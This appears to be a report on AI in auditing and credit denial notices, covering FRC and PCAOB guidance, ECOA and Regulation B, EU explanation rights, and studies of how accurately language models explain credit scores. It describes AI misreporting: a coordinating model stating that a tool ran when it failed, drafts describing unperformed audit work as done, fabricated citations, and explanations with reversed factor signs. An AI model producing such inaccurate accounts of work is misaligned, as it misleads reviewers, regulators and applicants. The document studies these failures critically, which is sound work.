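The most detailed official account of these risks is guidance that the UK's FRC published in March 2026. It covers generative AI and "agentic" AI, meaning systems that carry out several steps toward a goal with some autonomy. In its announcement, *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), the FRC called this the first such guidance from any audit regulator in the world.

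The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) is for the central teams that build AI tools at audit firms. It sorts language model errors into five kinds: hallucinations, omissions, distortions, faulty reasoning and inconsistencies. The draft about the wholesaler's customer has at least three of these, since it contains an invented confirmation, omits the email and treats a partial payment as enough.

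The FRC also describes errors that come from how people use a tool or how its parts fit together:

- An auditor uploads last year's memo as background. Some of it is out of date, so the new output leaves out important considerations.
- An auditor asks for a summary of a complex document without further instructions. The tool shortens every part by a similar amount and loses detail where it matters most.
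- A tool assesses a company's controls one at a time and adds up the results. Nobody has asked it to look for weaknesses the controls share, so the overall assessment may be too favorable.
- In an agentic system, the model that coordinates the work invents a conclusion and attributes it to another part of the system.

A coordinating model might write in an audit memo that an invoice-matching tool found no exceptions when the tool had failed to run. The audit file would then record a procedure that never happened, without anyone intending it. A reviewer would need the tool's own output to discover the error, because the memo would read the same as it would after a successful test.

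Two hypothetical cases in the guidance show how to document work that software has partly done. In one, a tool summarizes a company's board minutes. It divides the minutes into numbered passages it can cite, summarizes each meeting, looks for themes across meetings and combines the results. The auditor must still read the minutes to check that the summary is complete and accurate. The audit file records that the team used the tool to focus its review, and how the output affected further work and the conclusions.

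In the other case, a language model extracts signs of risk, such as refund terms, from each sales contract and evaluates the signs that call for judgment. Another component calculates a risk score. The auditor tests the contracts that score above a threshold, but does not check the tool's classification of every contract. The file records why it was appropriate to use the tool, which contracts it selected, what risks they showed and what testing the auditor did.

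A drafting model could easily summarize the second case as "we reviewed all sales contracts". That would be misleading, because software screened all the contracts and the auditor tested only some of them. The FRC notes that AI procedures can cover a whole population while giving less conclusive evidence about each item than traditional testing. A faithful memo therefore has to distinguish the software's work from the auditor's.

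The FRC argues that a firm may accept a higher risk of errors in an AI tool's output if the procedure still reduces the risk of a wrong audit opinion by more than the alternatives would. This makes sense for choosing which contracts to test, since a contract flagged by mistake only creates some extra work, but it is a poor argument for tolerating errors in a memo. If the memo reports a test that nobody carried out, reviewers will rely on assurance that the audit never obtained.

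The FRC suggests that a tool could include the "chain of thought" that led to its output, with references to the information considered, to stop auditors from misreading the output. A reviewer can follow the references to the source, but the chain of thought is less dependable because a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer.

### US regulators and the audit firms

US firms were using generative AI for memos before either regulator had issued guidance on it. PCAOB staff reported in *Staff Update on Outreach Activities* (2024) that some firms let employees use it for first drafts of audit memos. The staff had spoken mainly to larger firms, whose audit clients together made up most of the US stock market by value. Some of the firms did not allow generative AI in audit procedures because of concerns about privacy and reliability.

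Firms told the PCAOB that the person who used the tool remained responsible for the work and its documentation, and that they expected supervisors to review AI-assisted work as diligently as any other. The same diligence may not be enough for memos. A junior auditor who writes "we inspected eight invoices" is normally describing something they or a colleague did, and a supervisor can ask them about it. When a model drafts that sentence, it is not reporting work it did or saw, so the supervisor has to find out whether the person who submitted the draft knows that each step took place.

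The PCAOB has been slower than the FRC to issue guidance. In November 2025, board member Christina Ho said that the PCAOB had fallen behind on technology and that firms needed principles for using AI responsibly, including in documentation (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances*, 2025). A year later, the PCAOB's agenda, *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, included a research project on data and technology but no project to write an AI standard. The staff was planning guidance on how companies and auditors use "super intelligence", which appears to be the PCAOB's new term for AI in general.

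The four largest audit firms want guidance on AI before rules. Going Concern's *Firms (and Some Guy Obsessed With China) Have Weighed in* quotes their letters to the PCAOB. PwC said AI should be the board's top priority, and KPMG asked for a task force. EY warned that premature rules could hold back innovations that would improve audits. Deloitte warned that narrow rules would soon be out of date, but that moving too slowly would leave auditors without help.

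The firms have an obvious interest in avoiding new obligations, though they are right that detailed rules about particular tools would soon be outdated. But an auditor must have done the work a memo describes whatever tool was used to draft it, so the PCAOB could explain now how a firm should verify this when a language model wrote the description.

Audit firms and others also dispute how much weight inspectors should give to paperwork. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* reported that RSM, a smaller audit firm, urged the PCAOB to look at whether auditors used sound judgment and not just at "documentation formalities". AI drafting strengthens RSM's case in one respect, because a tidy file is weaker evidence of a good audit when anyone can produce a tidy memo in seconds. But evidence that a procedure took place is not a formality, because inspectors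 who arrive after the audit have few other ways to confirm that it did.

Standardized files might help. *AI and the Pursuit of Audit Quality*, another speech by a PCAOB speaker, discussed a proposal to develop a common structure for audit documentation and test it in selected areas of the audit. The speaker expected this to make AI tools easier to adopt and inspections more efficient. With set fields for the items inspected and the date of the work, software could quickly find missing entries. But a language model can fill in a field as easily as it writes a paragraph, so each entry would also need a link to the underlying evidence.

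In October 2026, the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the main professional body for US accountants, published a practice aid on the use of AI by companies in financial reporting and by auditors themselves. According to *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026), the AICPA warned that AI can distort evidence and audit judgments unless firms strengthen their controls, supervision and professional skepticism.

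### Errors in practice

The FRC's list of errors describes risks, not what its inspectors found in audit files. Barbour (2026), in *FRC issues new guidance to support audit firms using emerging AI technologies*, notes that the guidance is not a response to identified deficiencies in audit quality. In the US, according to *Audit Committees* (2026), PCAOB officials discussed their continuing assessment of auditors' AI tools at a meeting for company directors. The PCAOB shares its inspection results with the audit firm, but a company whose audit it inspected may not hear about them unless its directors ask.

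The best-known AI error by a large audit firm was in an advisory report, not an audit. In 2025, Deloitte Australia gave the Australian government a report on the system that penalizes welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The report cited academic works that do not exist and included an invented quotation attributed to a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version disclosing that it had used a language model, and refunded part of its fee.

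The case shows that a large firm's review process can let fabricated sources through, but it does not show how often this happens in audits, where the work and the rules are different. The fabrication came to light because the report was public, so an outside academic could read it and look up the references. An audit error might not be found this way, because audit files are confidential and outsiders have no public record of the procedures an auditor performed.

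The FRC suggests that firms test AI tools on ordinary, unusual and deliberately difficult cases before using them on audits. It expects many of these tests to be qualitative and leaves each firm to decide how many errors to tolerate. Its guidance gives no error rates for AI-drafted memos.

A firm could measure the most serious error by giving the drafting model files with known missing work, such as the wholesaler's file with its unanswered letter and four absent invoices. It could then count how many drafts describe the missing work as done and how many omit the credit manager's email. Repeating the test with a prompt for a memo "supporting the conclusion", and then with a prompt for only a record of the work, would show whether the instruction itself makes the model more likely to describe missing work as done.

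## Must a credit denial notice state the true reasons?

In the United States, a creditor must give the reasons that actually led to the denial, even when it used a complex model to decide. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the federal law against discrimination in lending. Regulation B implements the Act, and an official commentary interprets the regulation. But a lawful notice can be very short, and much of what a language model would naturally add is optional.

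### What the Act and Regulation B require

Congress passed ECOA in 1974 and added the right to reasons in 1976. Under the U.S. Code's *Scope of prohibition*, a creditor has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it takes adverse action, it can either state its reasons in writing or tell the applicant how to get them. If it chooses the second option, the applicant has 60 days to ask, and the creditor then has 30 days to answer. A statement of reasons meets the Act's requirements only if it contains "the specific reasons for the adverse action taken".

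Adverse action includes revoking credit, changing the terms of an existing arrangement, and refusing credit in roughly the amount or on roughly the terms requested. It does not include refusing further credit on an existing account when the borrower is behind on payments.

Regulation B adds that the reasons must be the principal ones. A creditor can't simply write that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or scored too low. The CFPB commentary fills in the details:

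- The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".
- If a scoring system led to the denial, the creditor may cite only factors that the system scored, and may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.
- If a person made the decision, the reasons must relate to factors in the applicant's record that this person actually reviewed.
- If one fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggers an automatic denial, the creditor must disclose that fact.
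- If the creditor had enough information to decide, it can't give "incomplete application" as the reason.

In the invented loan file, a notice that cites only the late payment breaks these rules by presenting a minor factor as a principal reason and by leaving out the debt payments.

The commentary does not specify how many reasons a notice must give, though the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. The commentary also allows several methods of choosing the reasons.

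### What a creditor can leave out

A creditor does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Under the commentary, for example, a notice may say "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". In the invented case, "debt payments relative to income" would probably be enough, without a percentage, cut-off or advice.

A language model asked for a helpful letter is likely to add details the lender has no duty to give, and each can be wrong, as in the draft that put debt payments at 54% of income instead of 45%. A model given only "number of open accounts" may also write that the applicant has too many when the scoring model penalized them for having too few.

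A checklist avoids most of these mistakes, but it gives the applicant less information. A lender that wants to explain more can keep the required reasons in fixed wording, taken directly from the decision system, and let the drafting model write only the optional explanation. Someone still has to check that explanation, because a false statement about a true reason can mislead the applicant as badly as a false reason would.

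The commentary also covers notices delivered by a third party, such as a car dealer relaying a lender's decision. The creditor is not liable for the third party's violation if the creditor provided the necessary information accurately and on time and maintained reasonable procedures to prevent such violations. A lender that sends its own letters would have trouble using this provision to blame the company that supplied its drafting model.

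### The separate list under the Fair Credit Reporting Act

Many denial letters contain a second list, which gives the factors that lowered the applicant's credit score rather than the reasons for the denial. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a creditor must say so if it based its decision even partly on information from outside sources, such as a credit report. If it used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and, in order of importance, up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries.

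*Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*, in Consumer Compliance Outlook, explains that the two laws serve different purposes. The FCRA also covers insurance and employment decisions, and its notice alerts people to the report behind a decision so that they can check the report for errors. The CFPB commentary states that listing the key factors behind a credit score does not satisfy ECOA.

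Suppose the lender in the invented case had also bought a credit score, and the late payment was the main factor that lowered it. Credit scores generally don't take income into account, so debt payments as a share of income would not appear among the score's key factors. The letter should then give the late payment as a factor in the credit score and the debt payments as the reason for the denial. A drafting model that received a list of score factors and a list of denial reasons could easily merge or swap them. Every item would still match something on file, so a reviewer would have to check which list each item came from.

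### Why the reasons have to be true

The notice is meant to deter discrimination and educate applicants, according to a 1976 Senate report that the CFPB cited in the Federal Register (2022). Congress also hoped the notice would increase competition among lenders.

The duty to explain deters discrimination only if the lender cannot choose a convenient reason. Most credit files contain something unflattering, so a lender that rejects someone because of their national origin could instead cite a credit history that really is short. But the law requires the notice to give the actual reason for the decision, so an investigator can look for applicants with equally short histories whom the lender approved. If there are many, the stated reason is probably false. This comparison would prove nothing if lenders were allowed to cite any true fact from the file.

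Applicants also need the true reason to correct a mistake. For example, an applicant's debt payments may look high only because the credit report still lists a loan they have repaid. A notice that cites debt payments gives the applicant a reason to check the listed loans and find the error. True reasons could also help competition, since an applicant who knows what counted against them can look for a lender that gives it less weight.

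Requiring the true reasons does less to educate applicants than to prevent discrimination. "Length of residence" is a lawful reason, but it gives applicants little they can act on. A drafting model told to be helpful is still not allowed to replace it with a factor the applicant can change. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that both the regulation's text and the law's purposes require faithful reasons, but they stress that this leaves open how a lender should measure faithfulness.

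### The withdrawn circulars on complex algorithms

The CFPB applied these rules to AI in two circulars, which are policy statements for the agencies that enforce consumer finance law. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with algorithms so complex that the creditor can't accurately identify its reasons for a denial. The CFPB's position was that a creditor may not use such an algorithm if that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand its own model is no defense.

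In a footnote to that circular, the CFPB noted that after-the-fact explanation methods, such as feature attribution, only approximate the model they explain. It wrote that creditors must be able to validate these approximations, which may be impossible with models that are hard to interpret. A drafting model that faithfully reports a bad approximation would still produce a false notice.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) says a creditor can't tick the closest reason on the checklist in the agency's sample forms if the true one is missing. The creditor has to change the form, or tick "other" and write in the reason. A reason can also be too vague. If an algorithm rejects someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would likely be inadequate, even if the creditor considers profession a guide to future income.

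In another CFPB example, a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where the customer shops. "Purchasing history" would likely be too vague a reason, and the lender might have to name the type of shop or goods. The CFPB cited a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the lender CompuCredit had limited credit lines because of spending at places such as pawn shops and night clubs. A language model could easily soften "purchases at pawn shops" to "recent spending patterns".

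Neither circular is in effect. The CFPB withdrew both on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, in a Federal Register notice (2025). The agency said the withdrawals were "not necessarily final" and that it would continue to review the documents. In June 2026, the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page still listed both circulars.

The CFPB gave general reasons for the whole group. It wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and would reduce the burden on companies, and it was cutting back enforcement. It did not say that either circular had misread the law on notices. It criticized some of its past guidance for going beyond the statutes, but its examples concerned other subjects.

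The circulars had never imposed duties of their own. Much of what they contained comes from rules that remain in force:

| Point in the circulars | Where it stands now |
|---|---|
| Reasons must be specific and principal | Regulation B |
| Reasons must describe the factors actually used | Official commentary |
| Ticking the closest reason on a form is not enough | Appendix C to Regulation B |
| Complex models get no exemption | Withdrawn as guidance, but the notice rules contain no such exemption |
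| Creditors must be able to validate after-the-fact explanations | Withdrawn as guidance |
| "Insufficient projected income" is likely inadequate if profession was the reason | Withdrawn as guidance |

Losing the point about validation matters most in practice. A lender whose explanation method identifies the wrong factors still violates the accuracy rule, but the notice rules themselves don't require it to test the method. A careful lender would test it anyway, since it can't otherwise know whether its notices are accurate.

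### What changed in July 2026

The CFPB has since amended Regulation B, but not the duty to give reasons. The amendments, in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), took effect on July 21, 2026. They made three main changes:

- The regulation no longer recognizes disparate impact, the theory that a neutral policy can be unlawful because it harms a protected group disproportionately and lacks adequate justification.
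- The ban on discouraging applicants now covers only statements that the creditor knows or should know would lead a reasonable person to expect worse treatment because of a protected characteristic.
- For-profit lenders may no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special purpose credit programs, which serve groups that would otherwise not get credit.

The CFPB left section 1002.9, which contains the notice duty, unchanged. It also determined that the rule imposed no new or revised disclosure requirements. Under the revised commentary, a creditor that rejects someone for not qualifying for a special program must still send the notice that section 1002.9 requires.

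The end of disparate impact liability could still make accurate reasons more important. Under the amended regulation, a neutral factor is unlawful only if it works as a proxy for a protected characteristic and the creditor designed or applied it intending to favor or disfavor people on that basis. Intent is hard to prove, and a false explanation may be one of the few pieces of evidence for it. If a drafting model writes inaccurate reasons at random, investigators will find it harder to tell a cover story from a software error.

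Two lawsuits challenge the amendments. The plaintiffs in the first, filed in Washington in May 2026, did not ask the court to block the rule while the case proceeds, and written arguments run until January 12, 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development group filed the second in October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). Even if the amendments survive, lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under the laws of states such as New York and Illinois (Greenberg Traurig, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, 2026).

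Another part of Regulation B requires lenders to collect data on small business loan applications. In May 2026, the CFPB removed the reasons for denial from that data, according to its summary in *12 CFR Part 1002*. Rejected businesses keep their rights under section 1002.9, but regulators and researchers lose a potential way to compare stated reasons across lenders.

### Enforcement over inaccurate reasons

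State and federal authorities have both objected to how lenders produce their reasons for denying credit. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. The attorney general mainly alleged that Earnest's automated underwriting put Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants at risk of unfair treatment, and that the company had not tested its models properly. Another allegation was that Earnest had sent some applicants inaccurate reasons for denial.

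The CFPB raised a similar problem in January 2025, in a special edition of its supervisory report on advanced technologies. Its examiners found that some lenders using complex credit scoring models had not done enough to make sure their methods for selecting reasons were accurate, and the CFPB directed those lenders to test the methods. Examiners were therefore acting on the concern in the 2022 footnote before the CFPB withdrew the circular.

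Both matters concerned models that score applicants and the systems that select reasons, not notices written by language models. They show that reasons can be unreliable before a drafting model receives them. They don't provide an error rate, because the settlement resolved allegations without a trial and the CFPB does not name the lenders it examines or publish their files.

Future enforcement will depend less on the CFPB, which said in its 2025 withdrawal notice that it was reducing its enforcement to what the law requires. States, bank regulators and the Justice Department can still act, and applicants can sue under ECOA themselves. But applicants see only the letter and have no access to the scoring model that could show the real reason for the denial. If the letter gives a plausible reason that matches their credit report, they have little cause to suspect that the real one was different.

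### Explanation rights in the European Union

EU law also requires a true account of an automated credit decision, but the lender usually has to provide it only if the person asks, not with the refusal. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people subject to certain automated decisions can request "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice explained in February 2025 what that phrase means, in the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case (C-203/22).

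A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had used an automated assessment to rate the customer as not creditworthy enough. The customer asked how the agency had reached this result. The agency resisted giving more detail, arguing that its method was a trade secret.

The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a mathematical formula or a description of every step of the calculation is not enough. The court suggested that an adequate explanation might show how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs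 the company's interests against the customer's.

An explanation of the kind the EU court suggested can require much more than a US notice. In the invented case, a US lender could write "debt payments relative to income". The EU explanation might add that the application would have succeeded with monthly payments below $1,400 instead of $1,800. The $1,400 figure can only come from running the application through the scoring model again with different payments. A language model that estimates it from the case file could produce a clear and convincing explanation that is wrong. The short US notice avoids this risk and reveals less about the lender's method, but it doesn't tell the applicant how much debt to pay off.

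Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates another right to an explanation. It applies when an organization bases a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The affected person can ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the decision and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this right does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it could also apply when a loan officer makes the final decision based on a model's score.

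Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. For consumer loans, the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive provides much of that right from November 20, 2026. When a lender uses automated processing to assess a consumer, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment and for a person to review it.

Under the AI Act as passed, Article 86 applies from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for credit scoring. The proposal would not change the date for Article 86, but it would postpone the provision that defines which systems are high-risk. A lender could therefore argue that, under the proposed timetable, nobody can use Article 86 against a credit scoring system until that definition applies.

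## Do AI-written credit explanations match the scoring model?

In recent tests on credit data, the best drafting model described the direction of a factor's effect correctly 98% of the time, and the worst did so about 60% of the time. The researchers measured this by comparing the text with feature attributions. A text can match the attributions and still give the applicant the wrong reason, because attributions describe the scoring model imperfectly.

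### From a score to a sentence

In most of these systems, software computes feature attributions for the applicant's score, and a language model then turns the largest ones into prose.

The first step is necessary because language models are poor at identifying on their own what drove a score. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, trained two scoring models on 39,239 loans from the online lender LendingClub. They asked three language models to name the four most important of 24 factors behind individual predictions. Without attributions or worked examples, the language models found between 6% and 23% of the true top four on average. Picking four factors at random would find about 17%. Two worked examples raised the best result to about half.

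When the researchers gave the language models the correct ranking of factors and asked them to repeat it, the models made one mistake in 3,000 outputs, changing "past 2 years" to "past 2 months" in a factor's name. But these outputs were plain lists that didn't state whether a factor had helped or hurt the applicant, and most of the serious errors in prose are about that.

### How the Shapley value works

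SHAP, the most common attribution method, is based on the Shapley value, a game theory method for dividing a team's winnings among its members. In credit scoring, SHAP divides the gap between the applicant's score and a reference score among the applicant's characteristics. It starts with a reference applicant, changes one characteristic at a time to the real applicant's value, and records how far the score moves each time. These movements can depend on the order of the changes, so SHAP averages over every possible order.

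Let v(S) be the score when the characteristics in the set S have the applicant's values and the rest have reference values. The Shapley value of characteristic j is the average of v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) over all orderings of the characteristics, where S is the set of characteristics that come before j.

In the invented loan file, the applicant has debt payments of 45% of income, one late payment and eight years in the same job. The model's score is 600 points, against a cut-off of 620. The reference applicant has debt payments of 30% of income, no late payments, three years in the job and a score of 660.

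Switching only the debt payments lowers the reference score by 70 points, and switching only the late payment lowers it by 10. Switching both lowers it by 76 rather than 80, because this model gives a late payment slightly less weight when debts are high. Switching to the longer time in the job adds 16 points, regardless of which other factors have been switched.

| Characteristic | Change if debts enter before the late payment | Change if the late payment enters before debts | Shapley value |
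|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments | −70 | −66 | −68 |
| Late payment | −6 | −10 | −8 |
| Time in job | +16 | +16 | +16 |
| Total | −60 | −60 | −60 |

Three characteristics have six possible orders, but only the order of the debts and the late payment matters here. The three Shapley values add up to −60, the gap between 660 and 600. A model with 17 inputs has more than 350 trillion orders, so software either samples some of them or uses a shortcut suited to the type of model.

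A faithful explanation of this score would be that debt payments at 45% of income did most of the damage and that time in the job helped. A drafting model can get this wrong in three ways:

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Value | "Your debt payments are 54% of your income." |
| Sign | "Your eight years in the same job lowered your score." |
| Rank | "The main factor was a late payment." |

Researchers measure these errors by the share of factors for which the text gives the correct figure (value accuracy), direction of effect (sign accuracy) or place in the order of importance (rank accuracy). A value error may never reach the applicant if the lender's notice leaves out figures. A sign error can present a factor that helped the applicant as a reason for denial, and a rank error can list a minor factor in place of a principal reason.

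### The audit by Pratama and Tseng

Pratama and Tseng built both steps on their 32,581 loan applications. Their scoring model combines a neural network with four learners that each add up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees. A second, much smaller neural network turns the five outputs into one probability of default. They computed attributions for the whole combination, so the attributions describe the model that makes the decision.

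They also used LIME, which makes many small random changes to an applicant's data, runs the scoring model on each version, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. They put the SHAP and LIME results on a common scale, averaged them, and passed the top four drivers to Phi-2, a Microsoft language model from 2023 with 2.7 billion parameters. They chose Phi-2, which is tiny by current standards, because it could run on the same ordinary hardware as the scoring model.

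The audited draft explained a 94% predicted probability of default. It left out the loan amount, which had an attribution of +0.33, about three times the next largest. Of the four factors it named, it got only the applicant's renting right and reversed the signs of the other three: venture purpose (−0.072), income (−0.057) and age (−0.009).

Age wasn't among the four drivers in the prompt. Phi-2 probably took it from the applicant's profile, which was also in the prompt. Pratama and Tseng suspect that associations from training overrode the supplied signs, since people commonly regard young borrowers and new ventures as risky.

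They conclude that a tightly constrained prompt can't guarantee a faithful text. That is probably true, but this case is weak evidence for it because the prompt was looser than they describe. The template they print has no instruction to keep to the listed drivers or preserve their direction. It also includes requests for a comparison with typical cases and a recommendation, which could lead the model to add material. They note that simple automatic checks would have blocked the draft.

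Two larger studies give a better idea of how often such errors happen.

### Error rates on credit data

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, tested five language models in late October 2026. One of their four datasets was German Credit, which contains 1,000 loan applications from 1970s Germany. They trained a scoring model on it and selected 100 applicants whom the model would refuse. For each applicant, each language model received the applicant's profile and the three largest SHAP values, and wrote an explanation of up to 250 words.

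| Drafting model | Value accuracy | Sign accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 92.7% | 93.0% |
| Mistral Large | 90.0% | 81.0% | 72.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 96.1% | 60.5% | 74.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 91.7% | 67.8% | 70.3% |

These rates are per factor, but each applicant receives a letter with three factors. In 100 letters, 98% sign accuracy means about six reversed directions, and GPT-4.1's 92.7% means about 22. Claude Sonnet 4.6 put about 48 of every 300 factors in the wrong position. A misordered letter has two or three factors out of place, so probably between 16 and 24 letters in 100 list the reasons in the wrong order.

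*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) evaluated 100 explanations written by an older DeepSeek model, each covering four factors, on credit, health, education and football. The explanations gave the correct value for 99.0% of factors, the correct sign for 95.8% and the correct rank for 90.0%, but 31 of the 100 contained at least one error. For the German Credit dataset, 3 of 20 did. These results come from the worst of four runs, which the researchers chose deliberately to leave room for improvement. A loop of checking and rewriting then removed most of the errors.

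The two studies score value accuracy differently. He and Martens count a factor as correct if the text gives no figure for it, so a vague text scores well. Van den Bulck and colleagues leave such factors out of the calculation.

Both studies used a language model to extract the claims from each text, which adds some error. Van den Bulck and colleagues checked 100 extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct. The mistakes were too few to explain the gap between the strongest and weakest drafting models.

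More expensive models were generally more accurate. The Anthropic and OpenAI models tested weren't their developers' newest, so current top models would probably score higher. The researchers used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, to check their own writing, but not to write explanations. The results for small models still matter to lenders, because a bank that doesn't want to send applicants' data to an outside company may run a small model on its own machines.

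### Why the errors favor plausible reasons

Van den Bulck and colleagues found that 86% of the sign errors across their four datasets presented a factor in the person's favor as a reason for the refusal. They call these errors "plausible falsehoods". The two small models made this error with more than half of the favorable factors they described, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

In the German data, 43% of the sign errors came from three facts that sound bad but had lowered the predicted risk: having no checking account, having no known savings, and having a credit history that the dataset labels "critical". GPT-4o mini never described any of them correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did so 80% to 94% of the time.

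He and Martens saw the same pattern in a student dataset, where the scoring model treated a lack of family support as a sign of success and the text described it as a disadvantage. The audited loan draft follows this pattern too. A reviewer who relies on common sense is likely to miss these errors, because the false statements are what most people would expect.

Some drafting models also seemed to invent reasons for the decision when the evidence didn't support it. In a third of the student cases, all three top factors pointed toward passing even though the scoring model had predicted failure. Two of the drafting models then presented favorable facts as problems, telling students who had never failed a class that their record showed past difficulties.

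Part of this problem may come from how these systems select the factors given to the model. Both the German Credit test and Pratama and Tseng's system selected the largest attributions regardless of sign, so a model explaining a refusal received factors that had helped the applicant. A US notice needs only the reasons for the denial, so a lender could remove the favorable factors before drafting. This would remove the most common opportunity for a sign error, but the lender would also need to withhold the rest of the applicant's profile, or the model could reintroduce those factors.

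### Differences between social groups

GPT-4o mini gave the wrong main reason more often for women than for men. On the German Credit dataset, it correctly identified the most important factor for 90% of the 60 men and 65% of the 40 women. It tended to put checking account status first regardless of the attributions. That was the true top factor for 57% of the men but only 38% of the women, so this tendency produced more errors for women.

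Hiding the applicant's sex or age from the drafting model doesn't prevent differences in accuracy between groups, because the errors depend on other facts in the file. With those details withheld, GPT-4o mini's rank accuracy was 64% for applicants aged 30 or over and 86% for younger ones. Van den Bulck and colleagues found 19 statistically significant differences in accuracy between groups or test conditions across the four datasets. None involved Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1, which made too few errors for a gap to show.

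More accurate models still treated groups differently in other ways. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given the applicant's race and explained hypothetical law school rejections, 38% of its letters to non-white applicants and 12% of those to white applicants stated that race and gender had played no role. This disclaimer took up space in letters limited to 250 words. Letters to non-white applicants mentioned about 15% of the additional factors in the file when the model was given their race, and 28% when it wasn't.

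GPT-4o mini also wrote more negatively about German borrowers aged 30 or over when the researchers changed their stated age to 25. Ministral 14B wrote more negatively about women's credit files than about men's, even when the researchers told it the women's files belonged to men. They could explain only part of that gap.

The researchers used small samples and a single prompt, and the gap in GPT-4o mini's main reasons was barely statistically significant. The two most accurate models showed no significant difference between groups when the researchers withheld protected characteristics, though a sample of 100 could easily miss a modest one. A lender can't assume that letters will be equally accurate across groups because the scoring model is fair.

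### When the attributions are wrong or incomplete

Tests of value, sign and rank accuracy use the attributions as ground truth. A lender has to check the attributions separately, because a better drafting model improves only the prose.

Pratama and Tseng compared SHAP and LIME on their own system. The methods shared eight of their top ten factors, but two random lists of ten drawn from the 17 available would share about six. LIME's top factor, owning a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP. The methods also ordered the eight shared factors differently. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.43, meaning that the methods agreed on the order of 20 of the 28 pairs. With so few factors, that level of agreement could be chance.

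LIME and SHAP can disagree without either being wrong, because they measure different things. LIME estimates how the score responds to changes near the applicant's actual values, while SHAP divides the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score among the factors. These rankings were also averages over many applicants. But a denial letter has room for only a few reasons, so the choice of method could determine which ones the applicant sees. Averaging the two methods' results, as Pratama and Tseng did, produces an order that neither method supports.

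They also found that income raised the predicted risk for some applicants and lowered it for others. Across 100 applicants, income's attribution took its more common sign only 53% of the time, compared with 79% for the size of the loan relative to income.

A sign can vary between applicants without being an error. In the worked example, eight years in the job earned +16 points against a reference of three years. An applicant with one year would get a negative value from the same model. If half of all applicants fall on each side of the reference, the signs will split evenly even though more years in the job always raise the score. Pratama and Tseng point out that income may also matter differently depending on the loan, because the same salary can be ample for a small loan and too little for a large one.

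A lender should worry if the sign changes for the same applicant when the software draws a new random sample. Pratama and Tseng don't report that test, but they did find that changing the inputs by about 1% moved the predicted probability of default by nearly 8 percentage points on average, so some of the instability comes from the scoring model. No explanation method will give stable reasons if such a small change can move the score that far.

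Attributions can also be correct and still omit what the applicant needs to know. In a logistic regression on the same data, a previous default was among the strongest predictors. In the combined model it ranked 16th of 17, because the lender's internal loan grade already reflected it. A letter based on the attributions would cite the loan grade and leave out the default. It would describe the model accurately, but "loan grade" tells the applicant little more than that they scored too low, and Regulation B doesn't accept a low score as a reason.

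The main reason for a low score can also depend on which applicants the lender uses for comparison. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes a simulated applicant who had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of their available credit. When this applicant was compared with a broad group who had narrowly passed, the delinquency was the largest reason for the low score. When the comparison was limited to passing applicants with similar delinquencies, the largest reason was credit use, although the applicant and the scoring model were the same. A lender must therefore choose a comparison group before it can state a reason, and Shanklin and colleagues found that the tests for choosing among explanations can disagree.

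### The case for simpler scoring models

A lender can avoid much of this by using a scoring model that people can read directly. In a traditional scorecard, each characteristic earns a fixed number of points, and the points add up to the score. Order makes no difference, so there is no need to average over orders. The lender can look up how many points the applicant lost on each characteristic, though it still has to choose a reference to measure the loss against.

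Scorecards built on logistic regression remain the standard in regulated consumer lending, according to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026). So the choice for many lenders is whether to give up a readable model they already have.

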